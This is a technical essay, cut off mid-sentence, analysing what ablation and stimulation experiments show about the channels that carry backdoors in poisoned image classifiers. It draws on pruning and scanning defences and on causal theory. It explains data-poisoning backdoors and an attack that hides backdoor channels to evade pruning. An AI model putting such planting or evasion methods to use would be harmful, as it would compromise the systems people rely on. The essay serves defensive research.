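# Necessity and sufficiency in ablation and stimulation studies of backdoor units

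## Backdoored image classifiers and the two claims made about their channels

A backdoored image classifier is a neural network that labels ordinary pictures correctly but gives a label chosen by an attacker (the target label) whenever a particular pattern (the trigger) appears in the picture. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built an early example from a detector of US traffic signs. The network reported a speed-limit sign about 90% of the time when a stop sign had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on it. On signs without the square, its accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor.

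Backdoors are a threat because many people do not train their own networks. They pay a company to train one, or download a finished one, and then test it on images they have set aside. Those images do not contain the trigger, so the test does not reveal the backdoor.

Researchers who study such networks often report that a few internal components, called channels, "carry" the backdoor. This can mean either that removing those channels stops the attack or that activating them alone produces the target label. Different experiments test these two claims, and one can be true of a network when the other is false.

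### From picture to class scores

A colour picture enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters across these grids. Each filter is a block of weights, typically three or five positions on a side, with one slice for each incoming grid. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds the products from all the slices into a single number. *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with two incoming grids and a two-by-two filter. At one position, the products from the first grid add up to 37 and those from the second to 19, so the output is 56.

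Sliding one filter over the whole picture gives a new grid, called a feature map or channel. Many papers call a channel a neuron.

Two operations usually follow the filter. Batch normalization shifts and rescales each channel using a single mean and variance for that channel (Dive into Deep Learning, *Normalization Layers*). These are fixed after training, so a picture gets the same result whatever other pictures the network processes with it (Dive into Deep Learning, *Batch Normalization*). ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because of ReLU, a channel can be silent on a picture, meaning it is exactly zero at every position.

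The next layer takes these channels as input, and so on up the network. The handwritten-digit classifier that Gu and colleagues used is small enough to describe in full. Its first convolutional layer turns a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels into 16 channels of 24 by 24, which an averaging step shrinks to 12 by 12. A second convolutional layer turns those into 32 channels of 8 by 8, and another averaging step shrinks them to 4 by 4. Two fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, then produce a score for each of the ten digits, and the highest score determines the label.

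Networks of the ResNet family, which most of the experiments on backdoors use, have many more convolutional layers and a simpler ending. They average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all its positions and pass the averages to one linear layer. The score of class $k$ is then

$$z_k = b_k + \sum_c w_{k,c}\,\bar a_c ,$$

where $\bar a_c$ is the average activation of channel $c$, $w_{k,c}$ is the weight from that channel to class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant. A channel in this layer therefore raises a class's score only if it is active and its weight for that class is positive. Its activity alone does not settle the matter.

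According to the textbook, training adjusts the channels to be useful jointly, so a feature such as an edge or a wheel may correspond to a particular mixture of several channels rather than to any single one. The same could be true of the trigger.

### Planting a backdoor with poisoned data

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker changes some of the training pictures and their labels but leaves the training procedure alone. The standard test bed is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 is old and small but still heavily used in late 2026.

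The attacker picks a share of the training pictures, pastes a small patch onto each, and changes their labels to the target. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) gives a white square of three by three pixels near a corner as a typical patch. If the target label is "airplane", the training set then contains pictures of cats, trucks and other things with a white square, all labelled "airplane". Training pushes the network to reduce its errors on all the pictures at once. Only the square links the poisoned pictures to the label "airplane", so the network learns to respond to the square. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark of attacks and defences, poisons between 0.1% and 10% of the training set, or 50 to 5,000 pictures on CIFAR-10.

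Clean accuracy is the share of pictures without the trigger that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered pictures from classes other than the target that the network assigns to the target label. ASR excludes the target class because, if the target label is "airplane", a triggered airplane classified as "airplane" is no evidence of an attack.

With the patch attack on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) are both high. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports a clean accuracy of 91.32% and an ASR of 95.03% for an 18-layer network at 10% poisoning. At that ASR, the network would classify about 8,550 of the 9,000 non-airplane test images as "airplane" once they carried the patch. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) reports an ASR of 100% for a similar network, with a clean accuracy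 of 93.6%, compared with 93.7% without a backdoor.

A backdoor sometimes lowers a network's accuracy on clean pictures. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, trained poisoned networks alongside near-identical twins whose training sets held at most ten poisoned pictures, and repeated this with eleven random seeds. The poisoned networks were about two points less accurate on clean pictures, a difference that a user with no twin to compare against would probably not notice.

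The twins also provide a baseline for ASR. Those that Xu and colleagues accepted as clean still had an ASR between 0.6% and 4.5%, presumably because any classifier mistakes a few images from other classes for the target class. ASR should therefore be compared with this range rather than with zero, and an experiment that lowers it to 2% has done about as much as it could.

### Channels that respond only to the trigger

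An attacker free to design the network could build the backdoor by adding a second network that detects the trigger and a final step that then overrides the classifier's label. Usually the user fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to get the same behaviour from the weights of an ordinary classifier. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether something like the separate trigger detector would still form inside it.

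In the digit classifier they found first-layer filters that appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. In the traffic-sign network they found no such filters early on, but the last convolutional layer was striking. They averaged the activations of that layer over clean pictures, averaged them again over triggered ones, and compared the two. Three groups of units were active on triggered pictures and inactive on clean ones, while the trigger left the rest unchanged. (This network had a looser goal than the CIFAR-10 example: its attacker wanted any wrong label, with no fixed target.)

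*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) repeated the comparison on a face-recognition network, whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, and on a speech-recognition network. It again found units in the final convolutional layer that were dormant on clean inputs but active on triggered ones. Much of the later work on backdoor channels starts from this observation.

Backdoor channels are less cleanly separated from ordinary ones than those first pictures suggest. One way to measure the separation is to run the classifier on each image with and without the trigger, compute how much a channel's activations change, and average over many images. Dunnett and colleagues, reviewing earlier work that did this across several layers, point out that most channels change at least a little and that the channels do not form two distinct clusters. The dividing line between backdoor and ordinary channels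 is therefore partly the researcher's choice.

A backdoor also does not need dormant channels. Liu and colleagues designed an attack that first removes the channels that are dormant on clean pictures, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then puts the removed channels back as decoys. In the resulting face-recognition network, clean and triggered pictures activated the same small set of channels. Liu and colleagues also suggest that a backdoor could work by suppressing channels that clean pictures activate, in which case a search for newly active channels would miss those channels.

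Even a perfectly clean pattern is only a correlation. Gu and colleagues recorded activations without altering the network, and their recordings are compatible with several different mechanisms. A channel might respond to the white square every time but have a weight close to zero for "airplane", so that its activity makes no difference. It might contribute to the airplane score alongside fifty others that would suffice without it. Or it might be the only route from the square to the label. The average activations would look the same in all three cases. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap between detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour in the internal features of language models.

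Gu and colleagues went beyond recording the units. They multiplied the input weights of the trigger-responding units in the traffic-sign network by up to 100, then retrained its final layers on Swedish signs. At the highest factor, accuracy on triggered pictures fell from 61.6% to 30.8%. This shows that the units influence the output, which the averages could not establish. But the trigger was still in the pictures and they had not removed any units, so the result doesn't directly test either claim. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, which would be hard to explain if the amplified units had been inactive on them.

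### The two claims

Suppose the CIFAR-10 network with the white square and "airplane" as the target has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, and twelve of them are inactive on clean pictures and active on patched ones. What would it mean to say these twelve carry the backdoor?

The removal claim is that the attack needs the twelve channels to work. To test it, a researcher holds these channels at zero, lets the other 500 operate as usual, and runs the 9,000 patched pictures of cats, trucks and other non-airplanes through the network. If ASR drops from 95% to 2%, the claim is true of these twelve channels. If it only drops to 90%, the attack can work without them.

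The other reading, the activation claim, is that the twelve channels are enough by themselves. To test it, the researcher runs the same 9,000 pictures without the patch and sets the twelve channels to the levels they would reach with it. If the network labels nearly all the cats and trucks "airplane", the activation claim is true. If it still labels them as cats and trucks, the backdoor also depends on something else the patch does to the network.

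The removal claim is roughly about necessity and the activation claim about sufficiency, but both terms need more careful definitions when they apply to a set of channels.

Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose the patch also activates forty weaker channels that together raise the airplane score above all the others. Removing the twelve channels then changes little, even though activating them alone would produce the airplane label. Suppose instead that the attack works only if the twelve activate and the channels that respond to fur and wheels drop. Removing the twelve then stops the attack, but activating them on a clean picture of a cat leaves the cat score high, and the classifier may still label the picture "cat".

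Both experiments also need a check that the network still works. Xu and colleagues note that a defence can reach a low ASR by destroying the model, so a removal result means little unless clean accuracy stays high. Wu and colleagues also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered pictures that the network assigns to their original class. A patched cat labelled "frog" counts as a failed attack, even though the classifier has not recovered. In the activation experiment, a large enough disturbance to almost any part of the network can change its labels, so the researcher needs to use activation levels that the trigger really produces, or show that the same treatment of other channels does not have the same effect.

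### Why defenders need to know which claim is true

Some defenders try to repair a suspect network by pruning, which means permanently deleting channels. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the defender has clean pictures but does not know the trigger. The defender measures how active each channel is on the clean pictures, deletes the least active first, and stops when accuracy on clean pictures falls too far. This works only if the deleted channels include enough of those that the attack depends on, which is the removal claim. Even if the deleted channels can produce "airplane" by themselves, deleting them may not stop the attack if other channels can produce it too.

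Other defenses try to detect whether a network has a backdoor. *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a scanner that needs the network and as little as one clean picture per class. It varies the activation of one internal neuron at a time and looks for any that raise the score of a single label whatever the picture shows. The scanner relies on a strong form of the activation claim, since it assumes that one neuron is enough. *ABS* states this assumption and warns that it may fail for more advanced attacks. Searching over groups of neurons would be possible in principle, but a layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples.

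A positive result from stimulation is not conclusive either. A neuron in a clean network may strongly raise one label's score because it detects a distinctive feature of that class, such as wings for "airplane". ABS therefore reconstructs a trigger from each suspicious neuron and flags the network only if adding that trigger to pictures of other classes reliably changes their labels.

A third approach uses both claims. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) describes a search for small changes to the neurons' weights and biases that cause the most errors on clean pictures. In backdoored networks, most of these errors went to the target label even with no trigger present, a much higher proportion than in a clean network. The method then prunes the neurons that are most sensitive to such changes. It chooses them using evidence about activation, but the repair works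 only if the removal claim is also true, which can be tested only by measuring ASR again after pruning.

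## What necessity and sufficiency mean for a set of channels

The removal and activation claims usually concern several channels at once, which makes "necessary" and "sufficient" ambiguous. A set of channels can be necessary for the attack even if no single channel in it is.

### Two functions of a set

Take one layer of the network, call the full set of its channels $N$, and pair every clean picture with a copy that carries the trigger. Two numbers then describe any set of channels $S$ in that layer:

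- $R(S)$ is the ASR on the triggered pictures when the researcher ablates every channel in $S$ and leaves the rest alone.
- $A(S)$ is the share of clean pictures from non-target classes that the network labels as the target when the channels in $S$, and only those, take the activations they have on the triggered copy.

If $S$ is empty, $R(S)$ is the ordinary ASR, and $A(S)$ is the small share of pictures that the network misclassifies as the target class anyway.

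To ablate a channel is to replace its activation with a value that does not depend on whether the trigger is present. Zero is a common choice, but the easiest value to reason about is the activation that the channel has on the clean copy of the same picture. Ablating $S$ in this way on a triggered picture leaves $S$ at its clean values and every other channel at its triggered values. Transplanting everything except $S$ into the clean picture produces exactly the same state, so

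$$R(S) = A(N \setminus S),$$

provided that later layers get all their information through this layer. For twelve channels out of 512, the activation experiment therefore measures what the twelve can do alone, and the removal experiment measures what the other 500 can do without them.

$S$ is a blocking set if $R(S)$ falls below a stated level, say 5%, and a sufficient set if $A(S)$ reaches a stated level, say 90%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI models, similarly defines a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. However, the survey's test for sufficiency copies the component's activation into a run on a reference input, where the other components are active too.

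The difference is large in an image classifier. If the researcher silences the other 500 channels, nothing in the layer supports the label "cat", and even a weak push towards "airplane" may be enough to change the label. In the definition of $A(S)$, the other channels keep their clean activations, so the twelve have to outweigh the evidence for "cat".

### Minimal sets, and what they do not imply

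A blocking or sufficient set is minimal if no smaller set inside it has the same property. A minimal set is not always the smallest one, since a network could have one minimal sufficient set of three strong channels and another of nine weak ones. To be certain of the smallest set in a layer of 512 channels, a researcher might have to test all of the about $10^{154}$ subsets. An experiment that finds a sufficient set of twelve channels therefore shows only that the smallest one has at most twelve.

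"Removing these twelve channels stops the attack" is a much weaker claim than "the attack needs every one of these twelve". The first means that $R(S)$ is low for the whole set, while the second means that removing any single channel would be enough to stop the attack. A blocking set of twelve may contain only three channels that are related to the trigger.

Requiring a blocking set to be minimal excludes irrelevant channels, but it does not justify the stronger statement. If a blocking set of twelve is minimal, ablating any eleven of them leaves the attack working. The twelve are therefore substitutes for one another, since any one of them can keep the attack working when the other eleven are gone. The members of a minimal sufficient set, by contrast, all have to act together, and if one is left out, the rest no longer produce the target label on clean pictures.

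Suppose that channels $a$ and $b$ each raise the target class's score by 5 when the trigger appears, and that no other channel in the layer responds to the trigger. The margin is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the target's on the clean picture.

| | Margin 4: either will do | Margin 7: both required |
|---|---|---|
| Activate $a$ alone | target label | correct label |
| Remove $a$ alone | attack works | attack fails |
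| Minimal sufficient sets | $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ | $\{a,b\}$ |
| Minimal blocking sets | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ |

Each of the two channels is sufficient but not necessary when the margin is 4, and necessary but not sufficient when it is 7, even though the channels and their weights are the same in both columns. So whether a backdoor has "either" or "both" wiring can depend on the picture as much as on the network.

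### When one kind of set determines the other

The bottom two rows of the table mirror each other. This pattern holds for any number of channels if ablation restores clean values and setting more channels to their triggered activations never weakens the attack. In that case, ablating a set of channels blocks the attack exactly when the set shares at least one channel with every sufficient set.

To see why, suppose that $S$ misses some sufficient set $T$ entirely. With $S$ ablated, all of $T$ still has its triggered activations. $T$ is enough for the target label and the other active channels cannot hurt, so the attack works and $S$ does not block it. Conversely, suppose that $S$ does not block the attack. Then the channels outside $S$ produce the target label between them, which makes them a sufficient set that $S$ misses. (On a single picture this is exact. For rates over many pictures,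 both definitions have to use the same cutoff.)

A channel that belongs to some minimal sufficient set also belongs to some minimal blocking set, and vice versa. Under these assumptions, the number of channels needed can differ between the two experiments, but the channels that contribute are the same in both.

The assumption that extra channels never hurt the attack can easily fail. Suppose $a$ and $b$ again add 5 each, a third channel $c$ responds to the trigger by lowering the target's score by 3, and the margin is 4. The full trigger adds 7, so the attack works. Channel $a$ alone adds 5, so $a$ is sufficient. But removing only $b$ leaves $5 - 3 = 2$, and the attack fails. So $\{b\}$ is a blocking set that shares no channels with the sufficient set $\{a\}$.

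Opposing units of this kind occur in language models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes small groups of neurons, called circuits, that can reproduce a model's prediction of the next word without the other neurons. Circuits of 20 neurons had an average score of 1.01 for matching the full model, where 1 is a match. A score can exceed 1 when the neurons left out were suppressing the word on balance. For some words, a small circuit was sufficient but not blocking, because it reproduced the prediction but ablating it left much of the word's probability in place.

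### Ten channels

The channels in a ResNet's last convolutional layer contribute additively to the class scores, so moving channel $c$ from its clean to its triggered activation changes the target's score, relative to that of the correct class $y$, by

$$d_c = (w_{t,c} - w_{y,c})\,(\bar a_c^{\,\text{trig}} - \bar a_c^{\,\text{clean}}),$$

where $t$ is the target. The transplant succeeds when the sum of $d_c$ over $S$ exceeds the margin, as long as no third class scores higher still.

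Suppose ten channels contribute 2 each, all the others contribute nothing, and the margin is 7. Three of the ten add only 6, but four add 8, so any four are sufficient. There are 210 such sets of four.

With all ten channels active, the total is 20. Ablating one channel leaves 18, well above the threshold of 7, so the label does not change. Ablating six leaves 8, and the attack still works. Ablating a seventh leaves 6, and the attack fails because the three remaining channels are too few to form a sufficient set.

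A researcher who activated channels would conclude that the backdoor needs four of them, and one who ablated channels would conclude that it needs seven. Testing channels one at a time would show no effect in either experiment.

If the margin rises to 17, forcing the label takes nine channels, because eight add only 16 and nine add 18. Removing one channel leaves 18 and removing two leaves 16, so two removals stop the attack. The network responds to the trigger exactly as before, but the backdoor now looks hard to produce by stimulation and easy to stop by ablation.

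The general rule takes one line. If any $k$ of $n$ equal channels suffice, the attack survives as long as at least $k$ remain, so it survives up to $n-k$ removals and fails at

$$n - k + 1 .$$

The two counts always add up to $n+1$, which is eleven here. For a given number of responding channels, the fewer channels it takes to set off the backdoor, the more must be removed to stop it.

The rule assumes that both experiments use the activations that the trigger produces. Suppose the channels are inactive on clean pictures and the researcher drives them at twice the level the trigger produces. Each channel then adds 4, so two channels, rather than four, are enough for a margin of 7. The removal count is still seven, but putting $k=2$ into the rule would predict nine.

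Because there are 210 sufficient sets, finding one of them does not show that the backdoor is located only there. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about removal in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If ablating a circuit changes a model's behaviour, this shows that the chosen ablation has an effect, but not that the behaviour has a unique location.

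### From thresholds to curves

Real pictures have different margins. Suppose that a third of the test pictures have a margin of 3, a third have 7 and a third have 17, with the same ten channels. The pictures with a margin of 3 switch to the target label once two channels are active, those with 7 once four are, and those with 17 once nine are. The two rates then change in steps:

| Number of channels | Target-label rate with that many active | ASR with that many removed |
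|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 67% | 67% |
| 7 | 67% | 33% |
| 9 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

With thousands of pictures and a continuous spread of margins, the steps merge into a smooth curve. The rate with $j$ channels active is the share of pictures whose margin is below $2j$. The ASR with $r$ channels removed is the share whose margin is below $2(10-r)$, so the removal curve is the activation curve in reverse.

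The number of channels needed depends heavily on the cutoffs. If "sufficient" means a rate of at least 90%, it takes nine channels, because the pictures with the largest margin have to switch too. If "blocking" means an ASR of at most 5%, it also takes nine, because the pictures with the smallest margin have to recover. These counts add up to 18 rather than 11, but the $n-k+1$ rule still applies to each picture separately, and it applies to the whole collection if both experiments use the same cutoff. At 50%, for example, the counts are four and seven.

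Channels also differ in strength, so the choice of channels matters as well as the number. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measured this in three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King* (Scar). For each question, Yavuz picked twelve neurons and copied in the activations they had when the model answered only the first step, whose answer is Simba. This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with twelve random neurons never did.

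Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. On the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. The effect grew smoothly with the number of neurons. The sum of the neurons' separate effects predicted a subset's effect fairly well, although the actual effect was typically about a fifth smaller. The additive example is therefore a reasonable first approximation for those neurons, but it may not suit backdoor channels in earlier layers, where contributions pass through more ReLUs.

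Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets that each changed the answer in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of 13 cases with a larger margin. The ten channels would suggest this pattern, because they have room for two separate groups of four but not two separate groups of nine. The result is suggestive at best, because Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after looking at some of the data, and the cases differ in more than their margins.

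### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Philosophers and statisticians had worked out versions of these ideas long before anyone ablated a channel. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, asks when a court can say that a defendant's act caused the damage. Let $X=1$ mean that the possible cause is present and $Y=1$ that the effect occurs. Writing $Y_{X=0}$ for what the effect would have been without the cause, Pearl defines a probability of necessity (PN) and a probability of sufficiency (PS):

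$$\mathrm{PN} = P(Y_{X=0}=0 \mid X=1, Y=1), \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P(Y_{X=1}=1 \mid X=0, Y=0).$$

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that introducing the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred.

For a set of channels $S$, PN is the share of successful attacks that fail once the researcher ablates $S$. PS is the share of clean pictures not already labelled as the target that switch to the target label when the researcher sets $S$ to its triggered activations. If ablating $S$ cuts ASR from 95% to 2% and never turns a failed attack into a successful one, PN is $93/95$, or about 98%.

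Pearl's firing squad is an example of the "either will do" case. Two perfect marksmen shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal. If both fired, the first man's shot was not necessary, because the second would have killed the prisoner anyway, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 0. If neither fired, a shot from the first man would have been enough to kill the prisoner, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is 1. The trigger corresponds to the captain, and the two channels correspond to the marksmen.

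Pearl also proves that adding independent alternative causes leaves the probability of sufficiency (PS) unchanged. In the ten-channel example, with an eleventh channel of the same strength, four channels are still enough to produce the behavior, but stopping it requires removing eight instead of seven.

Another example from Pearl shows that averages can hide effects on individual cases. A gambler betting on a fair coin wins half the time whether he bets on heads or tails, even though his choice decides whether he wins each toss. An ablation could likewise break the attack on some pictures and create it on as many others, leaving ASR unchanged. A researcher can count these changes by running each picture through the trained network with and without the intervention, whereas nobody can observe both outcomes for the same coin toss or patient.

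The philosopher J. L. Mackie dealt with causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient. A short circuit can cause a house fire, but it isn't sufficient, because something flammable must also be nearby, and it isn't necessary, because the house could catch fire in other ways. *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004), a set of University of Idaho course notes, gives Mackie's definition of a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Such a cause is called an INUS condition, after the initials of those four adjectives.

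Each of the ten channels fits that description when the margin is 7. A channel is insufficient alone but is a necessary part of a group of four. That group is sufficient but unnecessary, because any of the 209 other groups of four would also be sufficient. *INUS Conditions and Justification* describes the same structure in a six-question test that requires at least five right answers for mastery. No single question is necessary, and two wrong answers are enough to fall short of mastery, which matches $n-k+1$ with $n=6$ and $k=5$.

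The most accurate short description of a typical backdoor channel is probably that it is an INUS condition of the target label. This is a weak claim, because a channel needs to belong to only one minimal sufficient set to qualify. Shapley values provide more information by measuring how much each channel contributes, averaging its effect over every order in which the channels could become active.

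### The dispute over "necessary and sufficient" neurons

Neuroscientists have also argued over the words "necessary" and "sufficient". Optogenetics, a technique that controls neurons with light, lets an experimenter silence or activate a group of neurons. When silencing the group stops a behaviour and activating the group starts it, papers often call the group "necessary and sufficient" for the behaviour.

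Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, consider this a misuse of logic. In logic, a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for something is equivalent to it, as having four equal sides and four equal angles is equivalent to being a square. No group of neurons is equivalent to a behaviour. The Yoshiharas object most to "sufficient", arguing that a manipulation may be enough to trigger an effect without being enough to carry it out (quoted in Neurocritic, 2018, *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*). They prefer "indispensable and inducing" or, better still, a full statement of what each experiment shows.

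Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited*, illustrates the problem with the example of a brainstem structure said to be sufficient for a mouse's cries, even though the cries also require lungs and vocal cords. Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, adds that most such claims are averages over trials and animals and may not hold for each individual. He also writes that redundancy in the brain can produce false conclusions.

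The same applies to channels. Twelve channels depend on later layers to produce the label "airplane", and they produce it only on pictures where they can overcome another label's margin over "airplane".

Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that geneticists have long used the words as shorthand for the results of two experiments, one that removes a gene's function and one that adds it. Geneticists who call a gene sufficient don't mean that it would work in isolation. Anderson and Sternberg concede that the phrase is more ambiguous for groups, because different members may be responsible for the two results. They note that even for a single pair of neurons that controls feeding in fruit flies, activating one might be enough to start feeding, while stopping it might require silencing both.

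The concession matters more for backdoors than the defence does. With a margin of 7, the ten channels together are both blocking and sufficient, but no single channel is either. Anderson and Sternberg suggest roughly the wording "necessary and sufficient as a group", which is accurate in this case but would be false without "as a group".

Their essay also distinguishes permissive roles from instructive ones. Petrol is permissive because a car needs it to move but does not go faster with more of it. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it makes the car go faster. A channel could be permissive if every label depended on it, and removing it would then stop the attack by damaging the whole classifier.

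Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that when they built language model circuits from large components, ablating one task's circuit hurt that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit did. An accurate low $R(S)$ can therefore still be weak evidence about the backdoor in particular.

### Graded effects

A deeper objection is that "necessary" and "sufficient" are yes-or-no words, while channels contribute by degrees. In the ten-channel example, the seventh channel that the researcher removes is no different from the first. Removing it stops the attack only because six others were already removed. If the margin were 17 instead of 7, or the cutoff 50% instead of 5%, the same channels would get different labels. On this view, calling channels necessary or sufficient treats an arbitrary point on a curve as a fact about the mechanism.

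The threshold on a single picture is real, which partly answers the objection. A classifier gives a picture of a cat one label or another, and the attacker has no use for an airplane score that rises but stays below the cat score. The objection is stronger when the researcher pools many pictures, because the researcher then chooses the cutoff. Reporting both curves in full addresses this, since "sufficient at 90%" then names one point that readers can compare with others.

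Researchers can also measure the two effects on a continuous scale. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, did this for components of language models that look up a web address in a prompt. Their necessity score is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when they replace a component's value with its value from a control prompt. Their sufficiency score is the rise in that log-probability when they insert the component's value from the original prompt into a run on the control prompt. For channels, researchers can instead measure the change in the difference between the target class's score and the correct class's score. Removing one of the ten channels changes this difference by 2, whatever the margin, even though the label stays the same.

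## Removal experiments and what their counts show

Researchers cannot test every subset of a layer's channels, so they put the channels in some order and delete them one after another. This procedure, called cumulative pruning, gives the number of deleted channels at which the attack fails. That number depends on the order as well as the backdoor.

### Cumulative pruning

For a single layer, the steps are:

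1. Give each channel a score, such as its average activation on clean pictures.
2. Sort the channels by score.
3. Delete the first channel and measure ASR and clean accuracy.
4. Delete the next channel too, without restoring the first, and measure both again.
5. Continue through the layer and plot both rates against the number of channels deleted.

Deleting a channel usually means setting it to zero, but using another replacement value can change the result. A layer of 512 channels needs 512 measurements. The attack success rate (ASR) curve then gives $R(S)$ only for a chain of growing sets. The first set in the chain that brings ASR below the cutoff is a blocking set.

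Liu and colleagues pruned three backdoored networks in this way, starting with the channels that were least active on clean inputs. They pruned only the last convolutional layer of each network, because pruning later layers has a larger effect on behaviour. The face-recognition network distinguished 1,283 people, and identified anyone wearing the trigger sunglasses as one particular person. The speech network recognised the ten spoken digits, and a noise pattern made it output the next digit up. The third network identified traffic signs, and a Post-it note on a sign made it misclassify the sign.

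The curves had roughly three phases. The first channels pruned were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so removing them changed neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate (ASR). The next channels were activated by the trigger but not by clean inputs, and removing them made ASR collapse while clean accuracy held. After that, pruning removed channels that the network uses on clean inputs, and clean accuracy fell.

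The attack success rate (ASR) fell sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's channels were pruned, depending on the network. That is 174 to 210 channels in a layer of 256, the size of the speech network's last convolutional layer. Liu and colleagues stopped pruning when clean accuracy had dropped by just over 4%. By then ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

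The full defence adds a second step, which is to retrain the pruned network briefly on clean data. Liu and colleagues also tried retraining without any pruning:

| ASR left after | Faces | Speech | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning alone | 0% | 13% | 35% |
| Retraining alone | 0% | 44% | 92% |
| Pruning, then retraining | 0% | 2% | 29% |

Retraining alone stopped the attack on the face network with every channel still in place. A low attack success rate after both pruning and retraining is therefore weak evidence that the attack needed the deleted channels. Only pruning without retraining tests that directly.

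Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Poisoning*, test pruning without the retraining step. They study spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses over time, with backdoors planted through training examples that keep their original labels. They delete the units with the lowest firing rates in the layer before the output, about 1% of the layer at a time, and stop once clean accuracy has fallen by four points. Because the network is not retrained, any ASR that remains comes from a backdoor that survived the removal.

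### What the 68% measures

The ten-channel example shows why Liu and colleagues' result does not mean that a backdoor occupies about three quarters of a layer. The ten channels could be in a layer of 512, with 340 others silent on every picture and the remaining 162 used for ordinary classification. With a margin of 7, stopping the attack would still take seven deletions.

Suppose a researcher deletes channels in order of clean activity, lowest first, and the ten channels that respond to the trigger come just after the 340 silent ones. The attack then fails at deletion 347, or 68% of the layer. If the researcher instead deletes the channels with the strongest response to the trigger first, the attack fails at deletion seven, or 1.4%. The 340 extra deletions in the first case all remove channels that are inactive on every picture.

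The percentage therefore measures how far down the list the important channels are. It also gives an upper bound: if deleting 347 channels stops the attack, the smallest set that would stop it has at most 347 channels, but it could have seven or even one.

The bound is easy to tighten. The researcher can first remove from the set any channels that are silent on every picture, because setting them to zero changes nothing. The researcher can then restore the other deleted channels one at a time, leaving each one restored if the attack still fails. As long as deleting more channels never makes the attack work again, one pass through the set leaves a minimal blocking set. In the example, this reduces 347 channels to seven.

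A minimal set found in this way may still not be the smallest. Suppose one channel adds 6 and three others add 2 each, again with a margin of 7. Deleting the strong channel stops the attack, since the others add only 6. But if the three weak channels come first in the ranking, the attack fails only when the third is deleted. Those three form a minimal set, because restoring any one of them brings the total back to 8. Clean activity is a poor guide to which channels are strong, since a channel can be nearly inactive on clean pictures whether it adds 6 or 2.

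The steepness of the collapse is also little guide to how many channels respond only to the trigger. These channels all have clean activity close to zero, so they sit next to one another in the ranking and are removed within a short stretch of the curve. The drop would be steep whether there were ten of them or forty.

### Ranking channels by their response to the trigger

A researcher who knows the trigger can start with the channels that respond to it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, tried a simple version of this on AlexNet, an older convolutional network, trained to recognise 43 kinds of traffic sign. They scored each of the 128 channels in the last convolutional layer by its highest activation at any position, the measure that differed most between clean and triggered pictures, and removed the channels that scored above a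 threshold.

Removing the most strongly activated channels lowered the attack success rate (ASR) only from 81.61% to 48.42%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.91% to 95.21%. Lowering the threshold removed more channels, but ASR was still 42.99% and clean accuracy fell to 91.38%. The most strongly activated channels were therefore not a blocking set, at least not within a tolerable loss of accuracy.

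The attack may have survived because weaker channels were together enough to produce the target label. A high peak at one position may also contribute little to the final scores, or a strongly activated channel may have small outgoing weights. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also does not show that a blocking set must be large, because a different set of the same size might have stopped the attack.

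Trigger-activated change (TAC) is a more systematic score. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define it for channel $k$ of layer $l$ as

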